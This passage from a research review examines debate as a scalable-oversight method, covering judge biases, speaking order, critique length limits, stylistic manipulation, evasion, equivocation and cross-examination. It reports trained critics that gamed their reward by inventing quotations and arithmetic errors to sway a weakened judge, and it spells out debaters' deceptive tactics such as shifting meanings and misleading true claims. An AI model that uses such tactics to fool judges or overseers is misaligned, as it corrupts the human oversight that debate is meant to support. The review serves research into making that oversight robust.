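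The critique brought the larger Qwen judge's acceptance rate closer to the correct rate, but Opus went from accepting too rarely to accepting far too often. The critic was free to agree with the defender and usually did, so it drew Opus towards the defender.

Moving towards the critic can also be correct, and two judges did so mainly when the answer was wrong. As described earlier, the critique made the larger Qwen judge reject many more wrong answers but no more right ones. Gemini 3 Flash accepted wrong answers 20.5 percentage points less often and right ones 12.3 points more often.

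Unfounded attacks on right answers are a better test of whether anything else draws judges to the critic. Suppose a judge accepts 90% of right answers when it sees only the solution, and 60% when a critic attacks every one of them. The answers are all right, so errors in them cannot explain the 30-point drop. Some of the drop may come from the critic's position in the exchange and some from the way the critic writes. Giving the judge the same objections in neutral prose would help to separate the two.

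### One flaw is enough

A defender who presents a ten-step derivation needs the judge to accept all ten steps, while the critic needs the judge to doubt only one. This is reasonable in mathematics, where one false step can ruin a proof, but it also gives a dishonest critic many chances. If a judge has a 5% chance of believing any one unfounded objection, and these chances are independent, the probability that at least one of k objections succeeds is

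1 − 0.95ᵏ.

If each bad objection independently has a 5% chance of fooling the judge, the chance that at least one succeeds is 40% for ten objections and 64% for twenty. In practice, a judge who has seen through five bad objections may distrust the sixth, so the increase could be smaller.

The critic has a greater advantage if the judge treats a doubtful step as proof that the answer is wrong. In the DeepMind experiment, judges ruled on the final answer, which can be right even when the derivation has a gap. A critic who points out a real gap can therefore persuade the judge to reject a correct answer.

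The critic also reads the solution before choosing where to attack. In their blog post, Kenton and colleagues say that this gives the critic a clear advantage, at least with their current judge. Let v(x, y) be the probability that the judge accepts solution x after reading critique y. The best critique reduces this to its minimum over y, so a defender who chooses its solution well can secure at most

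max over x of [min over y of v(x, y)].

If the judge never makes mistakes, a right answer keeps v = 1 whatever the critic writes. When the judge is fallible, each additional critique the critic can choose from can lower the minimum v but cannot raise it, so a critic that searches widely enough is likely to find one that misleads that particular judge.

Kenton and colleagues regard this partly as debate working as intended, because the defender has to write a solution that will survive any attack. That pressure is useful as long as right answers survive more often than wrong ones. Allowing draws might have let the critic settle for a draw when it had no case, but in their preliminary runs, debates with draws did no better than training without a critic, and sometimes did worse.

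### The last word

When two sides take turns, the first speaker cannot answer the final speech. If each has three turns, the second speaker can answer three speeches and the first speaker only two.

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, tested whether this affects the verdict. They used questions with no agreed answer, most of them moral dilemmas, and kept the 145 on which each of four models held a consistent view even when the question was reworded. The four models (o3, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash) debated each other in pairs, with about 200 words a turn, and Claude 3.5 Haiku judged. Each pair held 290 debates in which the speakers took turns, with each model opening half. The second speaker won significantly more than half of these debates in five of the six pairs.

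The exception was the matchup between o3 and Gemini 2.0 Flash, which o3 won 76% of the time. A debater that much stronger than its opponent can win from either position, so the order can make less difference.

The design allows another explanation for the other five pairs. The opening speaker chose which position to defend, leaving the other to its opponent. Before choosing, it read a description of a judge whose views clashed with its own, and it often changed sides to suit that judge. But Haiku, which gave the actual verdicts, was not asked to adopt those views and was told to be objective. If Haiku shared the beliefs that opening speakers had abandoned, it would have favoured the second speaker's position regardless of speaking order.

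This is plausible, because Haiku chose the same side of a question in about 86% of its judgements of these debates, whoever was arguing. The four debaters were more persuasive when they defended positions they already held. Because the questions have no right answers, the experiment can't show whether the second speaker's extra wins made the verdicts less accurate.

Several of the same researchers guarded against this risk in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* by having both debaters speak simultaneously and swapping the order of their speeches. In 2024, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues had found that, on questions with right answers, there was no significant difference between speaking in turn and speaking simultaneously.

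Human judges may favour the first speaker. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, had people read debates about who committed the crime in a detective story. The judges were right 63% of the time when the side accusing the real culprit spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. The first speaker therefore won 63% of the debates when it was right and 59% when it was wrong.

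This evidence is weaker than it looks, because there were only four stories and the speaking order in each was fixed. The culprit's accuser spoke first in two stories and second in the other two. Some of the 22-point difference in accuracy may be because the mysteries in which the accuser spoke first were easier, and recruiting more judges would not solve that problem.

### Who describes the problem

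Human debates that OpenAI ran in 2019 suggest that the debater who describes the problem first can have an advantage. In these debates about short physics puzzles, an honest debater defended the right answer and a dishonest one defended a worse answer. Barnes, Christiano and colleagues report in *Writeup* that one debater could gain control of how the judge approached the question. Dishonest debaters often broke the problem down in the wrong way, then made claims that were individually true but led to the wrong answer. Debates seemed to go worse when the honest debater could only attack this case than when the honest debater built a case and the dishonest one attacked it.

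One of the puzzles is about what happens to the water level when a floating ice cube with a large air bubble inside it melts. The level stays the same, because only the submerged part of the cube displaces water, and that part has the same volume as the meltwater. But a dishonest debater could use true statements to make it seem that the level falls: the bubble takes up space, the air escapes as the ice melts, and the meltwater takes up less room than the cube did.

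An opponent who checks the three claims will find nothing false in them. To win, the opponent has to explain why the submerged volume matters, which means giving the judge a different way to think about the problem.

In a debate between a defender and a critic, the defender always describes the problem first, so the observation from 2019 suggests that judges are drawn towards the defender. This fits the earlier finding that judges often check an answer only within the defender's account of the problem. Judges could also favour whoever speaks last. The critic may struggle to replace a misleading account of the whole problem, but can easily claim that a particular line contains an error.

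Barnes and colleagues observed this while running and revising debates, mostly with a small in-house group, rather than in a controlled comparison. They also worried that speaking first or last might give a debater an advantage. Evan Hubinger had raised the known imbalance between attack and defence in Policy Debate, a competitive format.

The revised debate format gives both debaters the same role. They speak at the same time, and each supports its position with two to four claims in at most 250 characters. Each then has another 250 characters to object to the other's argument. A debater can concede an objection or challenge it, and one of the challenged objections becomes the subject of the next round.

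These rules prevent a critic from waiting to see the answer before committing to a position. But they also require the critic to make its own case, which for a programming problem might mean writing a second program. Elasky and Nakasako saw their worst failures in debates of that kind, so giving the two sides equal roles does not guarantee better verdicts.

### What trained critics wrote

In the DeepMind experiment, Kenton and colleagues trained critics with a judge's votes as the reward, and tried two sets of instructions. One told the critic to be an "Honest Broker" and confirm correct solutions. The other told it to give the strongest evidence against the solution and, if it could find no error, to point the judge to the part that needed the most attention rather than call the solution correct.

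The instructions made no lasting difference. Critics often conceded early in training and rarely did so by the end, and both versions learned the same adversarial habits. How well those habits worked depended on the judge:

| Judge | What critics wrote | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | Pointed out steps the defender had really skipped or failed to justify | The judge found this convincing |
| Standard | Quibbled over the wording of the problem, such as whether numbers were real or complex | Sometimes won a few votes, rarely a majority |
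| Standard, with 150 words allowed | Used bold type and emphatic language | The critic occasionally dominated |
| Weakened | Invented quotations, falsely said the defender had misread the problem, used bold type and capitals | Easily swayed the judge |

The reward helps explain why the quibbles persisted even though they rarely won. A quibble that won one of the judge's eight votes earned 0.125, whereas successfully confirming a right answer earned nothing. If the reward had required a majority of the votes, the quibble would also have earned nothing.

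Objections to skipped steps are harder to assess. The fault is real, so the judge is responding to more than style, but the solution can still have the right answer. Whether the judge should accept the objection depends on how often solutions that skip steps also have wrong answers.

Critics mostly bluffed against the weakened judge, which had little room to reason. Their valid objections were almost always about the defender's copying errors. When Kenton and colleagues let the defender reply, it also used bold type, capitals and accusations, but the judge still paid more attention to the mathematics than it had without the reply.

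In some of the runs where Kenton and colleagues told the defender to give wrong answers, they also told the critic to bring about the wrong verdict, this time with the weakened judge. At first the critic was vague, missed glaring errors and sometimes accepted faulty mathematics. Later it invented arithmetic errors, and the judge believed them. Training taught the defender to ignore its instruction but did not correct the critic, perhaps because the critic's reward encouraged it to attack right answers, which was part of its instruction.

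In their blog post, Kenton and colleagues describe critics who wrote in capitals and demanded that the judge reject a solution for what they called a catastrophic, irrefutable flaw. They call this judge hacking by the critic. That label seems fair for the invented quotations, but it is less clear that it fits the capitals. Training reinforces everything in a winning critique, including features that did not help it win. If critiques that identify real errors also use capitals, both habits will spread. Removing the capitals from saved critiques and asking the same judge to vote again would show whether the capitals had any effect.

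### Limiting the critic's words

Length had the most dramatic effect. Critiques had no word limit in the preliminary runs that collapsed. They grew much longer, and the critic won on almost every prompt. Kenton and colleagues attribute the critic's success to the judge's verbosity bias, a preference for longer text.

A longer critique also has room for more objections, and as the earlier calculation shows, the chance that at least one false objection succeeds can rise quickly with their number. The judge may also check each objection less carefully when there are more of them. A rule allowing only one objection, which the critic could still explain fully, would solve the problem if the number of objections is the cause, but it would not be enough if the judge simply prefers longer text.

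Kenton and colleagues limited critiques to 50, 100 or 150 words. They stated the limit in the prompt and reduced the critic's reward in proportion to any excess. The critic could still reason privately at any length, and the defender's first solution had no word limit.

This kept the critic from dominating, and the three limits gave similar results. At 150 words the critic became more aggressive and sometimes dominated, although the defender's accuracy stayed stable. The experiment tested no limit above 150 words, so it does not show at what limit training would fail.

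A word limit matters little when the objection is simple. In the secretary problem described earlier, the critic could explain in a sentence what the defender had overlooked about letter 9. But an error that appears only when several parts of a long argument are combined could take pages to explain. With 150 words, the critic might only be able to assert that the error exists, and the judge would have trouble telling this apart from a bluff.

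Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that a restricted critic may be unable to explain a subtle flaw, and that the judge may then endorse a wrong answer that a longer critique would have exposed. They suggest looking for stronger judges, different protocols or rules in the judge's prompt that would make such tight limits unnecessary.

### Style can help either side

Tests of model judges outside debate also show that presentation can change a verdict. Ye, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Justice or Prejudice*, define twelve biases and test most of them by changing how an answer looks without changing whether it is correct. In one example, two answers both correctly give 11 as the dot product of (−3, 5) and (−2, 1). The researchers pad one with chatty filler, or give it an invented book citation, and check whether the judge's preference changes.

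The robustness rate is the share of verdicts that stay the same when a comparison is changed. Ye and colleagues also repeat comparisons without changing anything, because a judge may be inconsistent even then. A robustness rate of 85% would be little cause for concern if the judge repeated its verdict on unchanged comparisons only 86% of the time.

One study of twelve biases tested six models and found that significant biases remained in some tasks. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026), which also covers twelve biases, found that even strong judges such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet were highly susceptible to several of them. Newer models may do better. The tests had no opponent who could point out that a citation is fake, so they provide little evidence of how well a debate would correct the bias. A defender could exploit the same weaknesses as a critic.

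Liu and colleagues used four short detective stories with known solutions to test how style affects people who judge debates. In each debate, one model accused the real culprit and another accused the innocent suspect whom readers had suspected most. The judges read six speeches but not the story. Each side first presented facts that favoured its case, then made its accusation, and finally replied to its opponent.

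The researchers then rewrote one side's accusation and reply using one of four manipulations. The table shows how many percentage points each manipulation moved the verdicts towards that side.

| Manipulation | What changed | Shift | 95% confidence interval | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anchoring | Where the argument brought back information introduced earlier | 9.2 | −2.4 to 20.4 | 0.105 |
| Fallacies | Added faulty reasoning, such as false dilemmas | 7.1 | −3.9 to 18.0 | 0.201 |
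| Jargon | Used technical or professional-sounding language | 7.2 | −3.9 to 17.8 | 0.201 |
| Verbosity | Made the speeches longer and added a supporting reason | 11.1 | −0.8 to 22.3 | 0.052 |
| All four together | | 8.6 | 2.9 to 14.2 | 0.002 |

Four of the 68 debates were unaltered, one for each story. The other 64 were manipulated, with two versions of each manipulation for each side. Of the 400 people who completed the experiment, Liu and colleagues excluded 31 who failed a check on the story or read implausibly fast. The other 369 each judged one debate.

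The combined effect of the four manipulations is statistically significant, but none is significant alone. Each had only about 80 judges, so the intervals are wide. The four estimates are too close together to show that any manipulation works better than another. Verbosity has the largest estimate, but the verbose speeches also contained an extra reason, which may have persuaded judges instead of the length.

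The 8.6 points measure the shift from a neutral starting point. People chose the manipulated side 67% of the time when it spoke first and 50% of the time when it spoke second. Manipulating the first speaker instead of the second therefore raised the first speaker's share of the verdicts from 50% to 67%. Half of that 17-point difference is 8.5 points, almost the reported 8.6.

Liu and colleagues selected the manipulated debates for their likely effect. Six language models judged each one alongside the unaltered version. A manipulated debate passed only if at least one model moved towards the manipulated side and none moved away from it. If it failed, the researchers generated a new one. The 8.6 points were therefore measured on manipulations that had already worked on a model, and ordinary jargon or long speeches might have less effect. This selection is fairly realistic for AI training, which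 also favours whatever works on the judge, although here the debates were selected by their effect on models and then judged by people.

The opponent also couldn't expose the manipulation, because its speeches came from the unaltered debate. In a real debate, it could point out a false dilemma or explain that a technical term added nothing, and the shift might be smaller.

The judges were also right only about half the time overall, so many were probably close to guessing. Undecided judges are easier to sway. In the logistic model that Liu and colleagues use, an effect large enough to move these judges by 8.6 points would move a judge who is otherwise right 90% of the time by only about 3 points.

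Recognising the manipulation may have protected some judges. The 88 people who correctly identified the manipulated side chose it 48% of the time, compared with 63% for everyone else. But they identified it after giving their verdict, so some may have called a side biased because they had already rejected it. Among those who explained their verdicts, people who focused on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the others. Better judges may look at physical evidence anyway, so this does not show that telling judges to do so would help.

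Liu and colleagues applied each manipulation equally to both sides, so their result shows that judges are drawn to a style, whoever uses it. Neither side was a critic in this report's sense, since each accused a suspect and attacked the other's case. The result would explain why judges are drawn to critics only if critics used these styles more often or more effectively than defenders. In the DeepMind experiment, defenders trained without a critic also learned to sound authoritative and to write approving comments in the judge's voice.

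### Does criticism look like competence?

A negative style comes more naturally to a critic than to a defender. In *Brilliant but Cruel* (1983), the psychologist Teresa Amabile had people read excerpts from positive and negative book reviews, and they rated the negative reviewers as more intelligent and competent but less likeable. If judges react to AI critics the same way, a critic could gain some credibility simply by objecting.

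Amabile's finding about book reviews may not apply to debates about mathematics. Her participants rated the reviewers, and a reader can find a reviewer clever without agreeing about the book. The quality of a book is also partly a matter of taste, while a judge can often check whether an equation holds. Researchers could test the effect in debate by showing judges either an approving or a disapproving comment from a critic, with both comments equally accurate and well argued, and then measuring how readily the judges believe that critic's next claim.

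## When one side shifts its meaning or avoids the question

A debater can mislead a judge just by leaving a question unanswered, or by using a word in one sense and later in another. OpenAI researchers encountered both tactics in 2019, in trials where people played the AI debaters. The main proposals for dealing with these tactics come from those trials.

### The trials of 2019

In the physics debates described earlier, Barnes and colleagues had one expert honestly defend the right answer and another defend a worse one before a non-expert judge. The puzzles came from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short problems that require careful thought but little calculation.

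In the first version, the debaters took turns writing up to 350 characters. The researchers planned to show the transcripts to paid online workers and compare their accuracy with that of people who had read nothing or only a single explanation. The workers hurried, so the researchers switched to more careful judges who could question the debaters. Even when very capable judges spent about an hour on a debate, the method did not work reliably.

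The researchers then set a target for judges to reach the right verdict more than 90% of the time, with at most ten minutes to read the debate and decide. They wanted more than a slight statistical edge for honesty. A target this high also takes few debates to test, because a judge who guesses between two answers has only about a 1% chance of getting at least nine out of ten right.

Informal debates did not reach the target. Barnes and colleagues report their experience but do not give error rates or say how far short the debates fell. Their account is good evidence that certain tactics exist and are hard to answer, but it cannot show how often the tactics succeed or how much any new rule helped.

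### Evasion, equivocation and misleading implication

Evasion means avoiding any answer definite enough to check. In one debate about a melting iceberg, the honest debater asked whether the water level would stay the same even if the ice had frozen unevenly, so that its density varied. The dishonest debater avoided answering by pretending not to know what "varying" meant and asking about another part of the puzzle.

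An honest debater might also have asked what "varying" meant, so a single reply like this rarely proves evasion. A pattern of evasion shows only over several turns, and the judges struggled to track which objections had been answered.

Equivocation means using one expression in two senses, so that each step of an argument is defended under a different sense. The argument has this form:

1. X is true.
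2. If X is true, then Y is true.
3. Therefore Y is true.

Suppose a debater argues for Y from two premises, that X is true and that X implies Y. X can mean X₁, which is true but does not imply Y, or X₂, which implies Y but is false. The debater claims to have meant X₁ when the opponent attacks the first premise, and relies on X₂ when the opponent attacks the second. Each defence works on its own, but neither sense of X makes both premises true.

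This happened in a debate about an iceberg floating in a tub of water, with a large air bubble inside the ice. The dishonest debater argued that when the air escapes, the iceberg sinks lower and its displacement increases, so the water spills over. Here X is "the iceberg's displacement increases" and Y is "the water spills over".

Some invented figures show where the trick is. Suppose the iceberg contains 1 m³ of ice weighing 920 kg, and the bubble takes up 0.1 m³ below the waterline. The air weighs almost nothing, so the iceberg must push aside 920 kg of water, or 0.92 m³. At first, 0.82 m³ of ice and 0.1 m³ of air are under water. When the air escapes and water fills the hole, the iceberg sinks until 0.92 m³ of ice is under water.

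| What "the iceberg" means | Displacement before | Displacement after | Does it increase? | Would an increase make the water rise? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The ice alone | 0.82 m³ | 0.92 m³ | Yes | Not by itself |
| The ice and the air inside it | 0.92 m³ | 0.92 m³ | No | Yes |

To expose a shift in meaning, the opponent has to explain both senses and remind the judge which one the argument depended on earlier. Barnes and colleagues thought this might sometimes work but found it unreliable in practice. They expected more trouble with concepts less familiar than volume, which most judges already understand.

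In a misleading implication, every claim stays true however precisely the debater words it, but together the claims suggest a false conclusion. In the ice cube puzzle described earlier, for example, three true claims about the bubble, the air and the meltwater wrongly suggest that the water level falls. Fixing the meaning of each word would expose an equivocation by making one premise false, but it would not help here, because the fault lies in the step from the claims to the conclusion.

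*Debate update*, a follow-up report by Barnes and Christiano, treats these as separate problems with separate remedies. To counter evasion, they used the structured rounds described earlier, in which the last round, about a single disputed objection, decides the whole debate. A debater who wants to avoid that objection has little else to discuss. A dishonest debater could still stall by repeatedly steering back to the same question, so a later rule deducted a small part of the score for choosing the next topic.

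To counter misleading implications, they added a question to every round about which answer is better, given everything both sides have said. An honest debater can then dispute the conclusion without having to find a false claim.

### Why the judge cannot punish every ambiguity

Structured rounds made equivocation easier because a debater had 250 characters for a whole argument, and each new round separated one claim from the context that had defined it.

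Making debaters lose whenever they speak ambiguously would not solve this, because honest debaters are ambiguous too. "The displacement due to the iceberg" may or may not include displaced air. It can mean the volume of ice below the waterline or the water that the iceberg's weight pushes aside. Even "weight" has two senses, because the surrounding air slightly reduces the force with which the iceberg presses down. An argument containing ten expressions with two senses each has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible readings, and nobody can narrow them down to one in 250 characters. The rule would penalise both sides, and it would penalise the honest side more often whenever the truth takes longer to explain than the falsehood.

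Some claims are hard to call true or false. Barnes and Christiano give the example of "The King of France is bald", since France has no king. Under their later rules, the judge therefore decides which of two answers is better instead of whether a claim is true.

If an expression has only two senses, the opponent can ask which one the debater means. But a debater who already sees which premise is under attack will choose the sense that protects it.

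### Questioning a copy that does not know what comes next

Cross-examination deals with this by putting the question to an earlier version of the debater. The questioner picks one of the opponent's earlier statements and writes a question of up to 200 characters. A copy of the opponent, restored to the moment just after it made that statement, replies in up to 200 characters. The exchange takes place outside the main debate, so the judge spends time on it only if the questioner quotes it. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, describes the same idea as erasing the opponent's memory of the debate and asking it to commit to whether a proposition is true or false.

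Barnes and colleagues illustrate the method by counting primes. The dishonest debater claims that there are five primes up to 10, though there are four. To support this, the debater splits the range at 5 and claims that there are two primes "between 5 and 10". If "between" includes 5, that claim is true, but the debater has counted 5 twice. If it excludes 5, the claim is false because the only prime is 7. When asked what "between" means, the copy says greater than 5 and at most 10. This excludes 5, so the honest debater can attack the claim about that range rather than the addition.

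In the iceberg debate, the question would be whether "the iceberg's displacement" refers to ice alone or to ice and air. There are three possible outcomes:

- **The copy answers consistently.** If it says ice alone, the opponent accepts that this displacement increases and attacks the step to the water spilling over. If it says ice and air, the opponent attacks the claim of an increase, because the air escapes instead of sinking with the ice.
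- **The copy answers inconsistently.** The opponent shows the judge the contradiction. The rules allow about ten attempts, and a copy that gives each answer half the time will produce both within ten attempts 99.8% of the time.
- **The copy refuses to answer.** The opponent rephrases the question and, if that fails, quotes the refusal as evidence of evasion. A debater who would not say whether a claim is true also can't rely on that claim later without the opponent producing the refusal.

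The copy must not know the later debate, because otherwise it could work out which premise was under attack and always give the meaning that protects that premise. Its answers would then be consistent but dishonest. Without that knowledge, the copy has to choose a meaning that leaves one premise open to attack.

A refusal is the hardest outcome for the judge, who must still decide whether it was reasonable. Barnes and colleagues suspected that a strategy that defeats cross-examination would probably combine evasion with inconsistency. They also worried about training, because the opponent is a copy of the same model. A debater would gain by being unpredictable to one copy of itself while staying consistent with the others, and they thought such a game has no stable solution.

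The rules also let the questioner choose which of the ten answers to show the judge, and this helps a dishonest questioner too. If an honest debater's copy answers carelessly 5% of the time, there is a 40% chance that at least one of ten answers will be careless, and the questioner can quote that one. Showing the judge all ten would reduce the risk but give the judge more to read.

An experimenter can easily restore an AI model to an earlier point in a debate by leaving out the later text, but people cannot forget on request. Barnes and colleagues suggested that human debaters replay the debate whenever an answer surprises the opponent, which relies on good faith. They also suggested, but had not tested, teams of two in which one partner waits outside, then answers the same question after seeing only the earlier part of the debate. The challenger's partner would try to tell the two answers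 apart. A commenter pointed out that a blind guess succeeds half the time, so any team with less than an even chance of winning should issue a challenge even if it suspects nothing.

American policy debate, a competitive format for students, has a three-minute cross-examination after each opening speech. Speakers answer these questions before they hear the reply to their speech, so the timing gives some of the same protection. *Suggestions for improving debate protocols in AI safety*, a blog post from May 2026, recommends that AI researchers learn from this format. Its author later added that it would be interesting to revisit the rules of 2019 and 2020 with today's models. Two former debaters who now work on AI debate replied that human contests teach more about how debate fails than about how to make it work.

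### What cross-examination adds in theory

The 2018 debate rules let a judge settle problems in PSPACE, which need only a polynomial amount of memory. Debate cannot settle problems outside PSPACE because a computer with enough memory for one transcript could work out who wins by trying every possible debate one at a time.

Some problems have intermediate steps too large to fit into any transcript. In a debate about the result of a very long computation, for example, the computation's memory may hold more than the judge could read. The dishonest debater can then describe the state at the halfway point vaguely and later interpret that description to suit whichever half the opponent attacks.

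With cross-examination, the opponent can ask a copy for any single bit of that halfway state. The copy isn't told which half is under attack, so its answers must be consistent, as if it had written out the whole state in advance. The judge then needs to read only a few bits of the state. Barnes and Christiano's proof extends debate to NEXP, the class of problems where a "yes" answer has a proof, possibly exponentially long, that a computer can check in exponential time.

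The proof assumes debaters with unlimited computing power. Barnes and Christiano later concluded that this assumption had made them too optimistic, because a real debater may be unable to find the flaw in a long argument even when its opponent answers every question consistently.

### Assuming that one debater is honest

The judges in 2019 were also told to assume that at least one debater was perfectly honest. If a judge found compelling evidence that a debater had lied or misled, that debater lost. If both debaters accepted a claim, the judge could treat it as true.

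Barnes and colleagues gave this instruction because catching one lie can be much easier than weighing two whole cases. They also reasoned that, in theory, honesty is the best strategy if an honest debater beats every dishonest strategy more than half the time, no matter how the judge treats a debate between two liars.

During training, when neither debater has yet learned the best strategy, two dishonest debaters may agree on a falsehood, which the judge would then accept. Barnes and colleagues also worried that a judge who rewards only complete honesty might give a debater nothing for becoming slightly less dishonest. A commenter replied that the debater who lies more blatantly will tend to be caught first, which would give some reward for lying less, although this depends on how judges treat errors on irrelevant points.

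The assumption can also fail when the defender and the critic are both simply mistaken. In Arcadia Alignment's random-walk problem, both gave wrong figures. A judge who checked only the critic's figure and then applied the rule would have accepted a wrong program.

A false statement by the critic is still evidence in the defender's favour. Suppose 65% of answers are right, and the critic says something false about 60% of the right answers and 30% of the wrong ones. If the judge is equally likely to catch a false statement in either case, catching one raises the probability that the answer is right from 65% to 79%, which leaves a 21% chance that it is wrong.

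### Scoring whether a reply meets the objection

The false endorsement and false rejection rates measure how often a judge is wrong, but not whether evasion caused the errors. To find out, researchers could divide each critique into its demands and label how the reply handled each one. They could then test whether the judge's verdicts follow those labels.

In *Auditing Pairwise Equivalence Judgments*, Byun, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe their system, in which one copy of Claude Sonnet 4.6 proposes biological explanations for unexpected experimental results and another copy criticises them. They used Claude Opus 4.6 to divide the critiques into 332 demands and label the replies.

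| Label | What the reply did | Share of demands |
|---|---|---|
| Conceded | Withdrew, corrected or weakened the claim | 61% |
| Answered | Took the demand on its own terms and gave a reason, evidence or grounds for refusing | 27% |
| Partly met | Engaged with the demand but left part of it unmet | 9% |
| Dropped | Did not take up the demand | 3% |

The copy that proposed the explanations dropped only about ten demands, so this set contains few examples of evasion. Byun and colleagues do not report checking the labels against human raters.

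The labelling model was told to ignore who was scientifically right. *Beyond Answer Sharing (2026)* also separates the relevance of a reply from the correctness of the answer it defends. A model judge scores each reply from 1 to 10 for "rebuttal precision", based on whether the reply addresses a specific argument, locates the error, explains it and shows its effect. Without this separation, a scorer might mark down a relevant reply because the answer it defends is wrong.

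But a relevant reply can still be false. Under Byun and colleagues' definitions, the gpt-oss defender's reply about n = 0 would probably count as "answered", even though it cited a special case that the program did not contain.

A concession does not prove that the objection was sound. Under the 2019 rules, an honest debater would do better to concede a false objection if they expected to win 90% of the time after conceding, but expected the judge to side with them on the objection only 80% of the time.

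Equivocation is harder to catch with these labels. If a debater defends the first premise using X₁ and the second using X₂, each reply answers its own demand. Someone has to compare the two replies to notice that the meaning has changed.

In *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis*, Henselmans, Prinzhorn and Libert (2026) asked nine models to resolve 200 moral dilemmas, then questioned each model about the likely weak points of its argument. Two model judges scored the answers and recorded whether each model's position stayed stable throughout.

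Only 2.1% of the scored defences outright contradicted or abandoned the original argument. The models more often hedged or weakened what they had said. Defences with poorly supported answers contained about 1.3 modal verbs (such as "might") per 100 words, compared with 0.9 in the others. A test for contradictions alone would therefore miss most retreats. Hedging may be appropriate, though, since these dilemmas have no agreed answer and a new question can be a good reason to qualify a view.

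### How far raters agree

The two model judges used by Henselmans and colleagues agreed 89.6% of the time on whether a defence had failed in any respect. Only 18.2% of the defences failed, so two judges failing defences at random at that rate would agree about 70% of the time. Correcting for this chance agreement gives a kappa of about 0.65. People reviewed the 352 disagreements, but reviewing only those cannot reveal errors that both judges made.

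In *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority*, Alnasser, Çetinkaya and colleagues (2026) directly compared a model judge with people. They challenged answers from 14 models and collected 32,340 replies. The judge recorded whether each model had maintained, modified, abandoned or replaced its original claim.

| Who was compared | Labels | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Model judge and human expert | All four | 0.52 |
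| Two human experts | All four | 0.54 |
| Model judge and human expert | Kept (maintained or modified) or given up | 0.67 |

Alnasser and colleagues conclude that much of the difficulty comes from the four-way distinction rather than the model judge. That is probably part of the explanation, but when the two people agreed on one of the four labels, the model judge matched them only 44.9% of the time, compared with 85.2% for the two broader labels.

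The broader labels would hide equivocation. A debater who retreats from X₂ to X₁ keeps the same words but weakens the claim, so the claim is "modified" rather than "maintained". *Peerify (2026)* has a similar difficulty with partial labels. Two models used authors' replies to decide whether reviewers' criticisms of scientific papers were justified. Claude Sonnet 4.6 often chose "partially supported" or "not supported" where GPT-5-mini had chosen "supported", and a person settled the disagreements.

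Tone is a poor guide to whether a speaker has conceded. Of the replies collected by Alnasser and colleagues, 33% contained an explicit apology. In 59% of those, the original claim was unchanged, so a judge who treated every apology as a concession would be wrong more often than right.

None of these projects tested whether a debate judge's verdicts follow the labels. A test could take a sound objection to a wrong answer and pair it with three replies of equal length: one that concedes the objection, one that addresses it, and one that changes the subject. The same judge would rule on each version. If the judge accepted the wrong answer equally often after all three, the kind of reply would have had no effect on the verdict.

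The nearest existing evidence comes from Elasky and colleagues, who found that the later speeches rarely changed the verdict in their three successful pairs. Judges who hardly respond to replies are difficult to fool with an evasive reply, but they also don't penalise a defender for evading. Critics in those debates made few false objections, so the result may not hold for critics trained to win.

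### Tests of evasive and equivocal answers

Model judges can mistake detail for a direct answer. *EvasionBench (2026)* contains answers that company executives gave to financial analysts. When an analyst asked for a figure and the executive listed specific actions without one, the benchmark's own model, Eva-4B, classified the answer as direct. Human raters classified it as intermediate because the number was missing. Five or six of the top models also misclassified 33.6% of the answers Eva-4B got wrong.

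Weaker judges can also mistake other faults for evasion. In *RankJudge*, Tang, Liu and colleagues (2026) planted one flaw in one turn of a conversation and paired that conversation with a sound one about the same document. They asked 21 model judges to identify the better conversation, the flawed turn and the type of flaw. One type was evasion, and another was self-contradiction, in which a later turn shifts a qualifier or reframes an earlier correct claim, much as an equivocating debater would.

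The strongest judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, used each label at a rate within two percentage points of its true frequency. The weakest used "evasion" 41.6 points too often. The seven types of flaw were about equally common, so that judge would have called more than half of the flaws evasion. If researchers told such a judge to punish evasion in a debate, it might punish defenders for other faults. Better instructions may not fix a judge's errors, because Claude Opus 4.7 remained less accurate than the older Opus 4.6 under all four rewritten prompts.

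*Truth or Sophistry?* (Shen, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) tested equivocation more directly. The researchers first checked that a model knew the answer to a factual question and did not give in to a false claim made without an argument. They then showed it up to three arguments containing a particular fallacy, and asked the question again after each. The table shows how often models avoided the wrong answer after all three arguments, on one of the four question sets. A straw man is an argument that misstates the opposing view.

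| Model | Equivocation | Straw man | Average of ten fallacies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 8% | 31% | 60% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 19% | 46% | 70% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 49% | 37% | 48% |
| GPT-4 | 65% | 61% | 71% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 92% | 86% | 90% |

Shen and colleagues conclude that equivocation is highly effective, and across all four sets Llama 3.1 405B resisted it only 29.4% of the time. But on the questions in the table, only the Llama models were especially weak against it. GPT-3.5 Turbo and DeepSeek-V3 resisted equivocation slightly better than they resisted the average fallacy. These models are all old now, and newer ones may do better.

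The test also mixed equivocation with misinformation, because the models that wrote the arguments could draw on invented facts. One of those facts, rather than the shift in meaning, may have caused a model to change its answer. No opponent replied to the fallacy, although a critic could do so in a debate.

There is less evidence about human judges. The detective-story debates of Liu and colleagues used seven fallacies, including straw men and false dilemmas, but not equivocation. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, each debater received an exact statement to defend, partly to stop debaters from exploiting ambiguous language. Without these statements, models trained to be truthful might have drifted towards the same position in different words. Competition mathematics also limits ambiguity, because the defender has to commit to a single final answer.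 Neither design would show how often a judge misses a change of meaning when the answer is a long explanation in ordinary language.

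## When an argument is too long or too hard to check

Cross-examination is no help against an obfuscated argument, because the debater who wrote it doesn't know where the fatal flaw is either.

### A flaw that neither side can find

Barnes and Christiano still ran into such arguments after changing their rules to deal with evasion and ambiguity. They call an argument obfuscated when:

- both debaters know that its conclusion is wrong;
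- a small number of false steps make it invalid;
- it is so long that checking steps at random is unlikely to turn up a false one;
- neither debater knows where the false steps are.

The honest debater can then say only that each step has a small chance of being wrong.

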